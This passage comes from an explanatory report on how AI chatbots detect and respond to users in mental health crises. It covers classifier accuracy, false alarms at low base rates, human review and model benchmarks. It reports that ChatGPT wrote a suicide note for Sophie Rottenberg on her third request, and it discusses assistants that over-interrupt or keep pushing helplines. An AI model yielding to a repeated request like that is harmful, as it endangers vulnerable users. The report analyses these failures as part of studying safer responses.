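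Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or may show in markers they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting may matter more. Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice have good reason to keep signs of mental illness out of them. These people might write more freely to a chatbot, and newer language models might understand them better. Both suggestions are plausible, but De Freitas offers no test of them. A test would require repeating the comparison on private chats with a current model.

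### Language models and real conversations

Two 2026 studies of chatbot conversations reached very different results. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the US, the UK and Canada, who donated their histories (187,093 conversations in all) and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. Of these users, 195 scored 10 or more, and the best classifier for identifying them had an AUC of only 0.59. It caught 49 percent of them and, judging by the other published figures, wrongly flagged about a third of the rest. The researchers concluded that it was too weak to justify silent screening of private histories.

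Depressed users did use ChatGPT somewhat differently. They had 14 percent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 10 percent for the others, and mental health came up in 5.7 percent of their conversations, compared with 3.1 percent. Still, about 94 percent of depressed users' conversations were about something else. Night use can also have causes other than depression. A nurse on night shifts, like Nadia, would look more depressed on this measure than a colleague who works days.

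Tieleman and colleagues did much better with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI. They adapted the open language model Qwen 3.5 27B to estimate a user's PHQ-9 score from the first week of conversation. On 422 users who were not in the training data, it had an AUC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 92 percent and a specificity of 64 percent. Its estimates were off by four points on average.

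People come to Ash to talk about how they feel, and many describe their mood and sleep without being asked, which gave the model something close to a disclosure. A typical ChatGPT history is mostly emails, homework and recipes. Ash's users were also unusually unwell. Only 83 of the 422 scored below 10, and the model wrongly flagged about 30 of them. It tended to overestimate mild cases and put only one of 29 users with minimal symptoms in the right band. Such a model could follow a depressed person's progress fairly well, but it would be a poor choice for a general assistant because most of the assistant's users are not depressed.

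The two studies also used different methods. Sehgal and colleagues used a simple statistical model that counted words in categories such as anxiety or negation. A large language model might extract more from the same histories, so their result is better understood as a minimum for what a current assistant could do than as a limit. It is unclear how much better an assistant would do, because the studies also differed in their users and text.

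### When two good models disagree

Small choices in how someone sets up a language model can change its rating of a person. Lin combined 11 open models with five prompt wordings, two versions of the transcript, two ways of reading the answer and four ways of building a score. Each of the 880 resulting "raters" rated the same 189 people.

No participant got the same verdict from every rater. Half of the raters flagged a participant whose questionnaire score was only 5. Even among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two picked at random disagreed on 40 percent of participants. The choice of model explained 30 percent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5 percent. In one experiment, reversing the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" typically moved the share of participants flagged by 21 percentage points,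 even though nothing about the participants had changed.

Recalibration can fix much of this. When Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy for the other participants rose from 61 to 75 percent and disagreement fell by half, though the raters still disagreed about one person in five. Larger models ranked people better but were no better at judging the overall severity of symptoms. These models were all fairly small, and the ones behind commercial assistants may well be more consistent. Still, a company that replaces its model or rewords its instructions could unintentionally change who gets flagged, and it would need new ground-truth data to notice.

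A program could also give no verdict when its confidence is low. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *DepressLLM* that their model's AUC on personal narratives rose from 0.79 to 0.90 when they counted only the cases where its confidence was highest. But the people left out may be the ones who most need help. Lin tried accepting a verdict only if at least 80 percent of the recalibrated raters agreed on it. Accuracy rose to 86 percent, but the rule left out 21 of the 45 depressed participants, compared with 22 of the 104 others.

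### Interviews that ask about the symptoms

Some studies report nearly perfect results, often because the text already contains the answer. For *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) interviewed 110 people twice. One interview went through the symptoms of depression in turn, and the other covered the person's life, including work, relationships and sleep. Language models then estimated each person's score on the symptom interview.

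The models were almost always right when given the transcript of the symptom interview, which is unsurprising because the person had just answered every question aloud. They did less well with the life history, though still well by the standards of psychology. But when Li and colleagues compared both sets of estimates with a separate measure, the PHQ-9, each had a correlation of about 0.54 with it. The near-perfect scores therefore show mainly that a model can repeat what someone has disclosed. The life history is a better guide to what an assistant could infer from ordinary conversation, although that interviewer also asked about sleep and mental health.

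Research on psychosis has a similar limit. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a language model rated the symptoms of people at high risk of schizophrenia from transcripts of clinical interviews and agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. But the interviewers had systematically asked about hallucinations and unusual beliefs. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) also uses clinical interviews, taken from depression trials, which it divides by symptom to estimate the severity of each.

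Such tools could help clinicians. But their results on interviews are weak evidence that an assistant would recognize psychosis in a user who mentions in passing that the neighbors are sending signals, or mania in one who isn't sleeping and feels invincible while driving, because nobody has asked these users the questions that made the interviews informative.

### Recognizing a state and predicting an act

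Many people who have suicidal thoughts never act on them, so a classifier could recognize such thoughts perfectly and still predict attempts badly.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Joseph Franklin and colleagues, *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, combined 365 studies spanning fifty years. It found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in that time.

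*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the algorithms were no better than traditional risk scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first. Many had hoped that machine learning would do better because it can combine hundreds of weak signs. The review covered 53 studies, with 35 million records in total, of algorithms that predicted suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 percent and specificity from 91 to 95 percent, depending on the outcome and the type of study. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

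One of the larger studies in the review followed more than half a million American outpatients who had seen a mental health specialist. Its algorithm caught 49 percent of those who were treated for self-harm within 90 days and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the rest. Results for teenagers look similar. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, another meta-analysis, gives a sensitivity of 51 percent and a specificity of 96 percent for self-injury without suicidal intent. When an outcome is rare, even a specificity above 90 percent produces many false alarms.

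These algorithms mostly relied on medical records, which an assistant usually lacks. But an assistant has what the user is typing at that moment, which could make prediction over the next few hours easier than prediction over the next year. The studies in the review don't show whether it does, because they were designed for hospitals and health insurers rather than for live conversations.

Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop using predicted risk to sort patients who have harmed themselves, and instead assess every patient's needs and offer all of them effective aftercare. An assistant could similarly ask Nadia what she meant and respond to what she says, without estimating the chance that she will attempt suicide. This approach would be harder to defend for deciding whether to call her sister, since that decision seems to need some estimate of danger.

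### Typical errors

Many mistakes come from words whose clinical and casual meanings differ. "I'm dead", for example, usually means that something was funny. In the study by Ernala and colleagues, one model had learned to associate words such as "creepy", "hell" and "help" with schizophrenia, so it flagged a healthy person who used them in casual conversation and when discussing pop culture. Newer language models take account of the surrounding words and should make fewer of these mistakes.

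Fiction is harder to tell apart from a real disclosure because the sentences can be identical. A novelist who asks an assistant to improve a character's farewell letter may not mention the novel, and a user in real danger may claim to be writing one. More context helps, but an assistant cannot recover a fact the user has left out, however skilled it is with language.

Questions asked on someone else's behalf can also mislead a classifier. A father who asks what it means when a teenager gives away her favorite things is worried about his daughter, but he uses the words that a classifier is built to detect. In the Reddit collections that Trifan and Oliveira used, the compilers had removed posts that stated a diagnosis. They valued this partly because it kept the classifier from confusing depressed people with relatives or doctors who write about depression. A company scanning live conversations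 can't clean up its data in this way.

Grief can make the ground truth wrong. A widow who sleeps badly, has no appetite and takes no interest in anything may score well above 10 on the PHQ, so a program that flags her would count as correct even if she is mourning rather than depressed. Other kinds of distress also overlap with depression. *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, found 31 categories of words associated with loneliness, 27 of which were also associated with depression. The language models in Lin's study had trouble separating depression from post-traumatic stress, although the participants' own questionnaires barely separated the two either. The models also tended to flag people who talked more, even when their depression scores were no higher.

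Speakers of other languages and dialects are more likely to be misunderstood. About 90 percent of the studies in the review that Northeastern University describes relied on posts in English, mostly from the US and Europe. *The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots* (2024) warns that the word lists behind some emotion detectors apply one culture's understanding of a word to everybody. Someone writing in a second language may type "I am finished" to mean they have completed a tax form, and a detector could misread it as despair. Newer models may help here too, since the one that rated people at risk of schizophrenia also performed well on transcripts in other languages.

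All of these errors are false alarms, but programs miss distress just as often in people who hide it or express it indirectly. De Freitas reports that many mental health apps responded more appropriately to an explicit statement about self-harm than to a vague one such as "I just want to suffer". Signs of depression can also depend on the subject. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, depressive symptoms were visible in how people told negative stories from their lives but not in how they told positive ones. A depressed user who only asks for help with a wedding speech might show no signs that a program could detect.

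A company can instruct its model to infer more or less from such hints. When Lin told the models to count only symptoms that people explicitly reported, the typical share of participants flagged fell by 27 percentage points. Such an instruction protects people from guesses about what they have not said, but it makes the model more likely to miss people who can't bring themselves to mention their symptoms.

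## Why rare crises produce many false alarms

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if very few of the people it examines are in crisis. The share of flagged people who are in crisis, called the positive predictive value, depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and on how common crises are in the group tested (the base rate).

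### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 percent show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. About 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.01 percent contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

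These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people and 0.07 percent is 560,000. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, which would make the first group 1.35 million if its share stayed the same. It is unclear whether it did. In its May 2026 announcement of safety summaries, OpenAI calls such cases uncommon but gives no new rate.

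OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially, because small differences in how it measures rare events can have a large effect on the result. It also compared its task to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test catches every case and correctly clears 99 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, it flags the one who is sick and about 100 who are not.

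### Calculating the positive predictive value

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The probability that a flagged user is in crisis is the probability that a user is both in crisis and flagged, divided by the probability that a user is flagged at all. The first of these is the sensitivity multiplied by the base rate. The second also includes the false alarms, so:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

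The table shows this for 800 million weekly users, with a base rate of 0.15 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent. "In crisis" here means only that a user shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis and flagged | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 |
| In crisis but missed | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Not in crisis but flagged | 7,988,000 | 798,800 |
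| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% |

The sensitivity and specificity in this example are assumptions, since OpenAI has published neither for its system. Common Sense Media also says outsiders don't know how many alerts about teenagers OpenAI's systems fail to send.

Even if the system caught every true case, with a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, the positive predictive value would rise only from 12 to 13 percent. The false alarms come from the 798.8 million people who are not in crisis, so to make its flags more trustworthy, a company mainly has to flag fewer of those people.

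A flag that is right 12 percent of the time is still informative. It raises the estimated chance that a given user is in crisis from about one in 670 to about one in eight. It would be careless to ignore such a flag, but also a mistake to record as fact that the user is in crisis.

False alarms also add up over time. Over a year, a system with a weekly specificity of 99.9 percent would flag about 5 percent of people who are never in crisis, if each week's errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, so a crime novelist or a night-shift nurse like Nadia may be falsely flagged repeatedly while most users never are.

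### The base rate is itself an estimate

OpenAI needed a way to detect the conversations behind its 0.15 percent figure, and its detector must have made errors too. Suppose the company counted flags without correcting for errors, and its detector had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. If the true rate is r, the share of users flagged is 0.9r + 0.001(1 − r). Setting this equal to 0.0015 gives a true rate of about 0.056 percent, little more than a third of the published figure. Of the 1.2 million people flagged, about 400,000 would be true cases and 800,000, or two in three, would be false alarms.

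This is less encouraging than the 57 percent in the table, even though the detector is the same, because 0.15 percent is now the share of users flagged rather than the true rate. At a specificity of 99.85 percent, false alarms alone could account for all of the 0.15 percent. A detector with a specificity of 99 percent would have flagged at least 1 percent of users, so OpenAI's must have had a higher specificity, unless the company corrected its count for false alarms.

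The published figure could also be too low. A detector that made no false alarms but missed half the true cases would report 0.15 percent when the true rate was 0.3 percent. The estimate also leaves out people who are planning suicide but don't say so explicitly.

Different detectors can produce different rates from the same text. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of AI models as judges of psychological safety, had three models look for crises in the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2 percent, Gemini 12.0 percent and GPT-5 10.7 percent. The three agreed on all but 204 items, which is good agreement by the standards of the field, yet Claude's estimated crisis rate was about 50 percent higher than GPT-5's. Crises were common in that material. If they had been as rare as OpenAI's figures suggest, a much smaller disagreement could have doubled or tripled the estimate.

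### A crisis filter tested on two sets of messages

Few studies of crisis detection calculate what their results would mean when crises are rare. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a filter made by the health technology company Verily. The filter is a language model with detailed clinical instructions. It first classifies whether a message shows a crisis, and then what kind.

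The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages. Half described crises, with 100 messages each for abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence toward others and mixtures of these. The other half were ordinary health messages about topics such as appointments, bills and test results. Two clinicians labeled every message and almost always agreed. A second test used 794 messages written by people, again half about crises, from a safety dataset published by the chip company NVIDIA. Clinicians reviewed that dataset's labels and changed 55.

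Nelson and colleagues compared Verily's filter with general-purpose moderation models from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The table's last four columns give the positive predictive value they projected if crises made up 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 percent of messages.

| Model | Crises missed | False alarms | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulated messages (900 crises, 900 others)* | | | | | | |
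| Verily | 9 | 7 | 38% | 56% | 72% | 87% |
| OpenAI | 523 | 1 | 68% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| NVIDIA | 217 | 220 | 2% | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| *Messages written by people (397 crises, 397 others)* | | | | | | |
| Verily | 7 | 56 | 3% | 7% | 12% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 47 | 40 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 32% |
| NVIDIA | 37 | 45 | 4% | 7% | 14% | 30% |

On the simulated messages, Verily's filter correctly classified about 99 percent of each group. OpenAI's model missed more than half of the crises, partly because it was not designed to detect all of these categories. It caught 68 percent of the messages about suicide but only 10 percent of those about neglect. Its flags were still the most likely to be correct, because it raised only one false alarm.

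That single false alarm in 900 ordinary messages is weak evidence, however. It is consistent with a specificity anywhere from 99.4 percent to nearly 100 percent, so the projected value of 68 percent could be anywhere from 30 to 95 percent. To tell whether its specificity is 99.9 or 99.99 percent, a company has to check tens of thousands of ordinary messages.

All three models had poor predictive value on the messages people had written. Verily's filter still caught 98 percent of the crises, but it also flagged 14 percent of the other messages. If 1 percent of messages were crises, about 14 in 15 of its flags would be wrong.

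Even the lowest base rate in the study, 0.5 percent, is ten times OpenAI's estimate for suicidal messages. At 0.05 percent, the formula gives Verily's filter a positive predictive value of about 6 percent if it performs as it did on the simulated messages, and about 0.3 percent if it performs as it did on the others. Both figures are somewhat too low, because the filter also screens for other kinds of crisis and so would have more true cases to find.

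It is hard to know which test is closer to real use. The ordinary messages in the first test were easy to classify, since a question about a bill rarely resembles a suicide note. The second test used messages related to mental health, which are harder to classify than the requests for code and recipes that make up much of an assistant's traffic, so specificity in real use may well be higher than in that test. All the messages were in English and had no surrounding conversation. Verily funded the study and employed all but one of its authors. They still concluded that even the best models would produce too many false alarms to work without human oversight.

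### Results from real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how an AI judge had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged those six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2 percent, but only 55 percent of its flags were correct.

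About 1 percent of the conversations in this sample were true cases. If the same judge worked equally well where only 0.15 percent were true cases, about 15 percent of its flags would be correct. Six true cases are too few to show that the judge catches every case, and its real sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent.

The study also shows the effect of moving the threshold. The judge assessed each conversation four times. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, one positive result triggered a flag. After setting aside those that Ash's own classifier had already caught, the researchers sent 276 conversations to clinicians, who confirmed 45. For another 10,000 from December, a flag required at least three positive results. Clinicians read 68 conversations and confirmed 35. Under the stricter rule, the share of confirmed cases rose from about one in six to one in two, and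 clinicians read roughly 200 fewer conversations, although some of the difference may come from the change of month.

The stricter rule also seems to have missed few important cases. In September, 318 conversations had one or two positive results, and the researchers found none in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them.

### When a false alarm is worth the cost

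Whether a positive predictive value of 12 percent is good enough depends on what the company does with the flag. Let p be the probability that a user is in crisis, B the benefit of acting on a true case, and C the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)C, so a company should act when p > C/(B + C).

Suppose an unneeded line about a helpline causes a user one unit of annoyance, and the same line is worth 500 units on average to someone in crisis, even though many will ignore it. The expected benefit of showing the line then exceeds the expected annoyance whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. If the assistant shows the line to 100 people, one of whom is in crisis, the total annoyance is 99 units and the expected benefit is 500.

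Suppose that an unneeded police visit does 1,000 units of harm, because it is frightening and humiliating and may go badly wrong, while a visit to someone in crisis does 4,000 units of good. A visit then does more good than harm on average only if the chance of a crisis is above 20 percent. Sending police to the same 100 people, one of whom is in crisis, would do 99,000 units of harm and 4,000 units of good.

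All of these values are invented. To justify a visit when the probability of a crisis is 1 percent, the benefit of visiting someone in crisis, B, must be more than 99 times the harm of a false alarm. B is the value of a life multiplied by the chance that the visit prevents a death that would otherwise have happened. Most people with suicidal thoughts never act on them, so B could fall short even if a life is worth far more than 4,000 annoyances. If visits do people in crisis more harm than good on average, B is negative and no probability is high enough to justify a visit.

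The probability p must also refer to the event that the action is meant to prevent. A police visit is meant to prevent an attempt that night, but the flag detects explicit signs of planning or intent, and is right about those 57 percent of the time. If one in twenty people with such signs were in immediate danger, p would be about 3 percent, which is below the 20 percent threshold for a visit.

Even a response that barely burdens users isn't always justified. If most people in crisis already know the helpline number, showing it might be worth only 50 units to them, and the threshold rises to 2 percent. This is a reason to make the response more useful as well as the classifier more accurate.

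A milder option also raises the threshold for a drastic one. If the assistant can show a helpline, a police visit has to be better than the helpline, not just better than nothing. On the numbers above, replacing the helpline with a visit adds 3,500 units of benefit in a true case and 999 units of harm in a false alarm, so the threshold for a visit rises from 20 to about 22 percent.

The strongest argument for graded responses is that a mild response can improve the estimate. Suppose Nadia has been flagged and has a 12 percent chance of being in crisis, and the assistant asks whether she is thinking about suicide. If 80 percent of people in crisis would say yes, and 1 percent of the others would say yes as a joke or by mistake, a yes raises the probability to 92 percent and a no lowers it to about 3 percent. People may answer less honestly if they expect a yes to bring the police. But the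 question intrudes little, and it lets Nadia disclose her state of mind or correct the inference.

The formula does not specify who chooses the values. A company may act too readily because it counts the lawsuit that could follow a missed case but overlooks the embarrassment of people it wrongly flags. The formula also adds up gains and losses to different people, and someone who is well may reasonably object to a police visit no matter how much similar visits help others.

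### What human reviewers add, and what they read

A company can also have people check its flags before taking drastic action. OpenAI, for example, has mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases when it decides whether to tell the police about threats to others. Human review works as a second test on a group with a much higher base rate, because the classifier has already removed most of the people who are not in crisis.

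The classifier with a specificity of 99 percent flags about 9.1 million users a week. If reviewers recognized 90 percent of the true cases among them and dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms, they would pass on 972,000 true cases and about 399,000 false alarms. The positive predictive value would rise from 12 to 71 percent, but the share of true cases caught would fall from 90 to 81 percent. The gain in predictive value would be smaller if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, such as treating a farewell letter written for a novel as real.

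At five minutes per user, reviewing 9.1 million flags would occupy almost 19,000 full-time reviewers. Even at a specificity of 99.9 percent, the company would need about 3,900. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A company with few reviewers has to raise its threshold for flagging, leave flags waiting or act without review.

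To check a flag, a reviewer also has to read someone's private conversation, which *aipsy-judge* doesn't count when it says that a false alarm only "costs a human a second look". In the example, reviewers would read the conversations of about eight million people a week who are not in crisis. A reviewer who dismisses a flag spares the person an unwanted call or visit, but has already read the conversation. One member of OpenAI's team, whom the Pulitzer Center article calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

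Review is least intrusive when a company reserves it for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong. The assistant can show Nadia a helpline number without anyone reading her messages, but someone probably should read them before anyone calls her sister.

A company could estimate how often its flags are right by reviewing a random sample of 1,000, which would give the positive predictive value to within two or three percentage points. Counting the people in crisis it misses is harder. In the example with a specificity of 99 percent, only about one unflagged user in 6,600 is in crisis, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of thousands of people who had given no sign of trouble to find one missed case.

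## What a flag changes in the conversation, and whether it helps

An assistant can respond to a flag within seconds, long before any reviewer reads the conversation. Some responses are so slight that Nadia might not notice them. In other cases, the assistant doesn't give her the answer she wanted or passes her message to a model she didn't choose.

### From a gentler reply to a different model

The mildest response to a flag is more careful wording. OpenAI's October 2025 account of sensitive conversations includes a sample reply to a user who would rather talk to AI than to people. The assistant says it is there to add to what other people give the user, and asks what makes talking to AI feel easier. In another sample reply, to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the assistant acknowledges the fear, says that no outside force can steal a thought, and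 suggests slow breathing and talking to a doctor or friend.

A helpline banner is harder to overlook, and it shows the user that the system has detected something. ChatGPT's break reminders may look similar, but they appear for all users during long sessions, so they don't mean the assistant has concluded anything about the user's mind.

A refusal burdens the user more. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold information that could help people harm themselves, so a toxicologist or crime writer who asks the same question may not get an answer either. The most drastic response within the conversation is to switch to a different model. The user may have chosen the original model for its style and may be paying for access to it.

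### Sophie Rottenberg and the case for detection

Some people tell a machine what they hide from everyone else. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a screening interview with a virtual human in which participants who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was controlling it. An assistant is also available when other help isn't. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of American adults who need mental health services receive no treatment, and that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m.

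In *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025), the journalist Laura Reiley describes her daughter Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. In the fall of 2024, Rottenberg, who was 29, used a popular prompt from Reddit to set it up as a therapist called Harry. Around early November, she wrote that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to, because it would destroy her family. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone immediately. She also told it that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist.

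In December 2024, Rottenberg told her parents that she was suicidal, but she described the crisis as temporary and told them not to worry. She died in February 2025. Her family found the conversations that July, after her best friend thought of checking the chat logs. NPR's headline, that she told no one except ChatGPT, is therefore not quite accurate. But nobody close to her knew how severe her distress was, and three months before her death she had given ChatGPT a plan with an approximate date.

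A better classifier would have added little, because Rottenberg had disclosed her plan outright and the chatbot had recognized the danger. The failure was in how it responded. ChatGPT gave her long lists of suggestions, including the 988 crisis line, and Reiley thinks the bullet points made the suggestions easy to ignore. It twice refused to write a suicide note but complied the third time she asked.

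NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts. Whiteside would have started by asking what Rottenberg's suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before they began. She also thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do so.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in other people and might still be alive, though nobody can check this. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week randomized study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported greater loneliness and less socializing, but lonely people may use assistants more. Reiley also suggests that her daughter may have kept her worst thoughts from her therapist for fear of being committed to a hospital. In that case,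 she might also have told a chatbot less if she had expected it to alert someone.

### Whether asking, or offering a helpline, prevents harm

Detection can save a life only if the assistant's response leads to something that helps. The assistant could ask directly about suicide. Mental health services ask this routinely, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organizations, requires them to screen everyone aged 12 or older with a validated tool. This shows that the profession considers the question worth asking, but not how many attempts it prevents. The answers can also mislead. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

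The evidence for helplines is better, at least for people who use them. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that helplines reduce immediate risk among callers. But they also cite research on search engines, which found that showing people a helpline number did little to make them use it. A banner therefore helps only people who call because of it.

Even a small share could be many people. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week called because of a banner, that would be 12,000 calls. OpenAI's October 2025 account doesn't give the actual share.

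After a flag, an assistant could also offer immediate help, such as a short self-help exercise. In a study cited by Ajmani and colleagues, Tumblr showed such an exercise to people who had searched for terms related to self-harm or suicide. It reduced their self-hate, but that doesn't necessarily mean fewer suicide attempts.

Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a human trained to assess risk and get them into care. She would like such a person to be able to join the conversation. This might help more than a phone number, but it would bring a stranger into an exchange the user had thought was private.

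### What OpenAI's evaluations measure

For its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms, 42 percent fewer in those about emotional reliance and 52 percent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give GPT-4o's rates of undesired replies.

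The clinicians agreed with one another about 71 to 77 percent of the time, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two raters who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so 75 percent is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each rejected a fifth of the replies at random, they would agree 68 percent of the time. In another study, cited by Peart and colleagues, three psychiatrists agreed poorly about 360 chatbot replies because some gave priority to safety and others to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings has to decide whose idea of a good reply to follow.

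OpenAI also estimated that replies in real use failed to comply fully with its own guidelines 65 to 80 percent less often, depending on the subject. All of these figures measure replies, not whether users felt better, called anyone or stayed alive. Reiley writes that Harry said many of the right things, so some of the replies her daughter received might well have passed such a test.

A company could measure the effect on users by randomly assigning them different responses and asking them weeks later how they were doing. But it would have to keep track of people because they had seemed distressed, which raises another privacy problem unless they volunteer.

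### An independent test with scattered warning signs

Peart and colleagues tested whether models respond as well when a user mentions signs of distress in passing over a long conversation as when the same signs appear in a single message. They worked with three mental health support workers in London, who help people with practical tasks and have to judge when small worries add up to something serious. Together they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each at one of three levels of severity.

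In each scenario, a user asks over 21 messages for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the kitchen. The user also gives five hints of trouble, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The hints come all together in the last message in one version, and one at a time, every fifth message, in the other. Another language model rated each final reply on a scale from ignoring the distress, through sympathy and gentle or firm suggestions to get help, to putting the user's safety before the task.

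Two of the support workers had decided in advance how strong a reply each scenario called for, and the researchers used the lower answer where they differed. The table shows the percentage of replies that were at least that strong, and the percentage that at least gently suggested getting help.

| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested help, hints together | Suggested help, hints spread out |
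|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 96 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 100 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 94 | 57 |

Every model responded more weakly when the hints were spread out, and four of the six almost never met the standard. GPT-5.5 still suggested getting help in 71 percent of those conversations, so most of its failures were replies that the support workers considered too mild.

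Some of these replies might suit the user better than what the support workers wanted. If Nadia mentions poor sleep while asking for a recipe, she may prefer to get the recipe first. The scores measure only how often models did too little, because a reply met the standard if it was at least as strong as the support workers expected. A model that interrupted every task to ask about the user's safety would have scored 100 percent.

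Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' own guidelines may explain some of the differences. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the assistant must not override what the user has asked for, whereas under Anthropic's, Claude should protect the user's interests and volunteer information the user would want. If so, Claude scores higher partly because it is more willing to go beyond the user's request. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

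The researchers used the models without the instructions, classifiers and memory that companies add to their apps, so ChatGPT might respond quite differently from GPT-5.5 in the table. A version of Claude classified the replies and could have favored those from other Claude models. This probably didn't affect the results much, because one of the researchers scored 80 replies without knowing how the hints had been delivered, and those scores closely matched Claude's.

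### What people in crisis say helped them

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI assistant during a mental health crisis, which could mean anything from a family fight to suicidal thoughts. Four said they had been actively suicidal. About a third had no professional or friend available at the time, a third feared being judged, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. Many mainly wanted to vent.

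Most of the 53 respondents were satisfied with the conversation, and 60 percent then did something that crisis specialists recommend. Some used a coping technique the assistant had suggested, while others sought professional care or talked to a friend or relative. One called the assistant "a life-saving bridge" because it calmed them enough to call their therapist in the morning. But none reported contacting a helpline, even when the assistant repeatedly recommended one. One respondent became frustrated because the assistant "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and eventually went to sleep.

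These results are encouraging about assistants and discouraging about referrals, but the sample was small, and its members had volunteered through a mental health charity and described events from memory. Even if 5 percent of such people contacted a helpline, about one in 15 groups of 53 would include nobody who had. People who died or became much worse after such a conversation were also unlikely to take part.

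In a larger British survey, commissioned by the charity Mental Health UK and cited by Peart and colleagues, 66 percent of people who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20 percent said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11 percent reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9 percent said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

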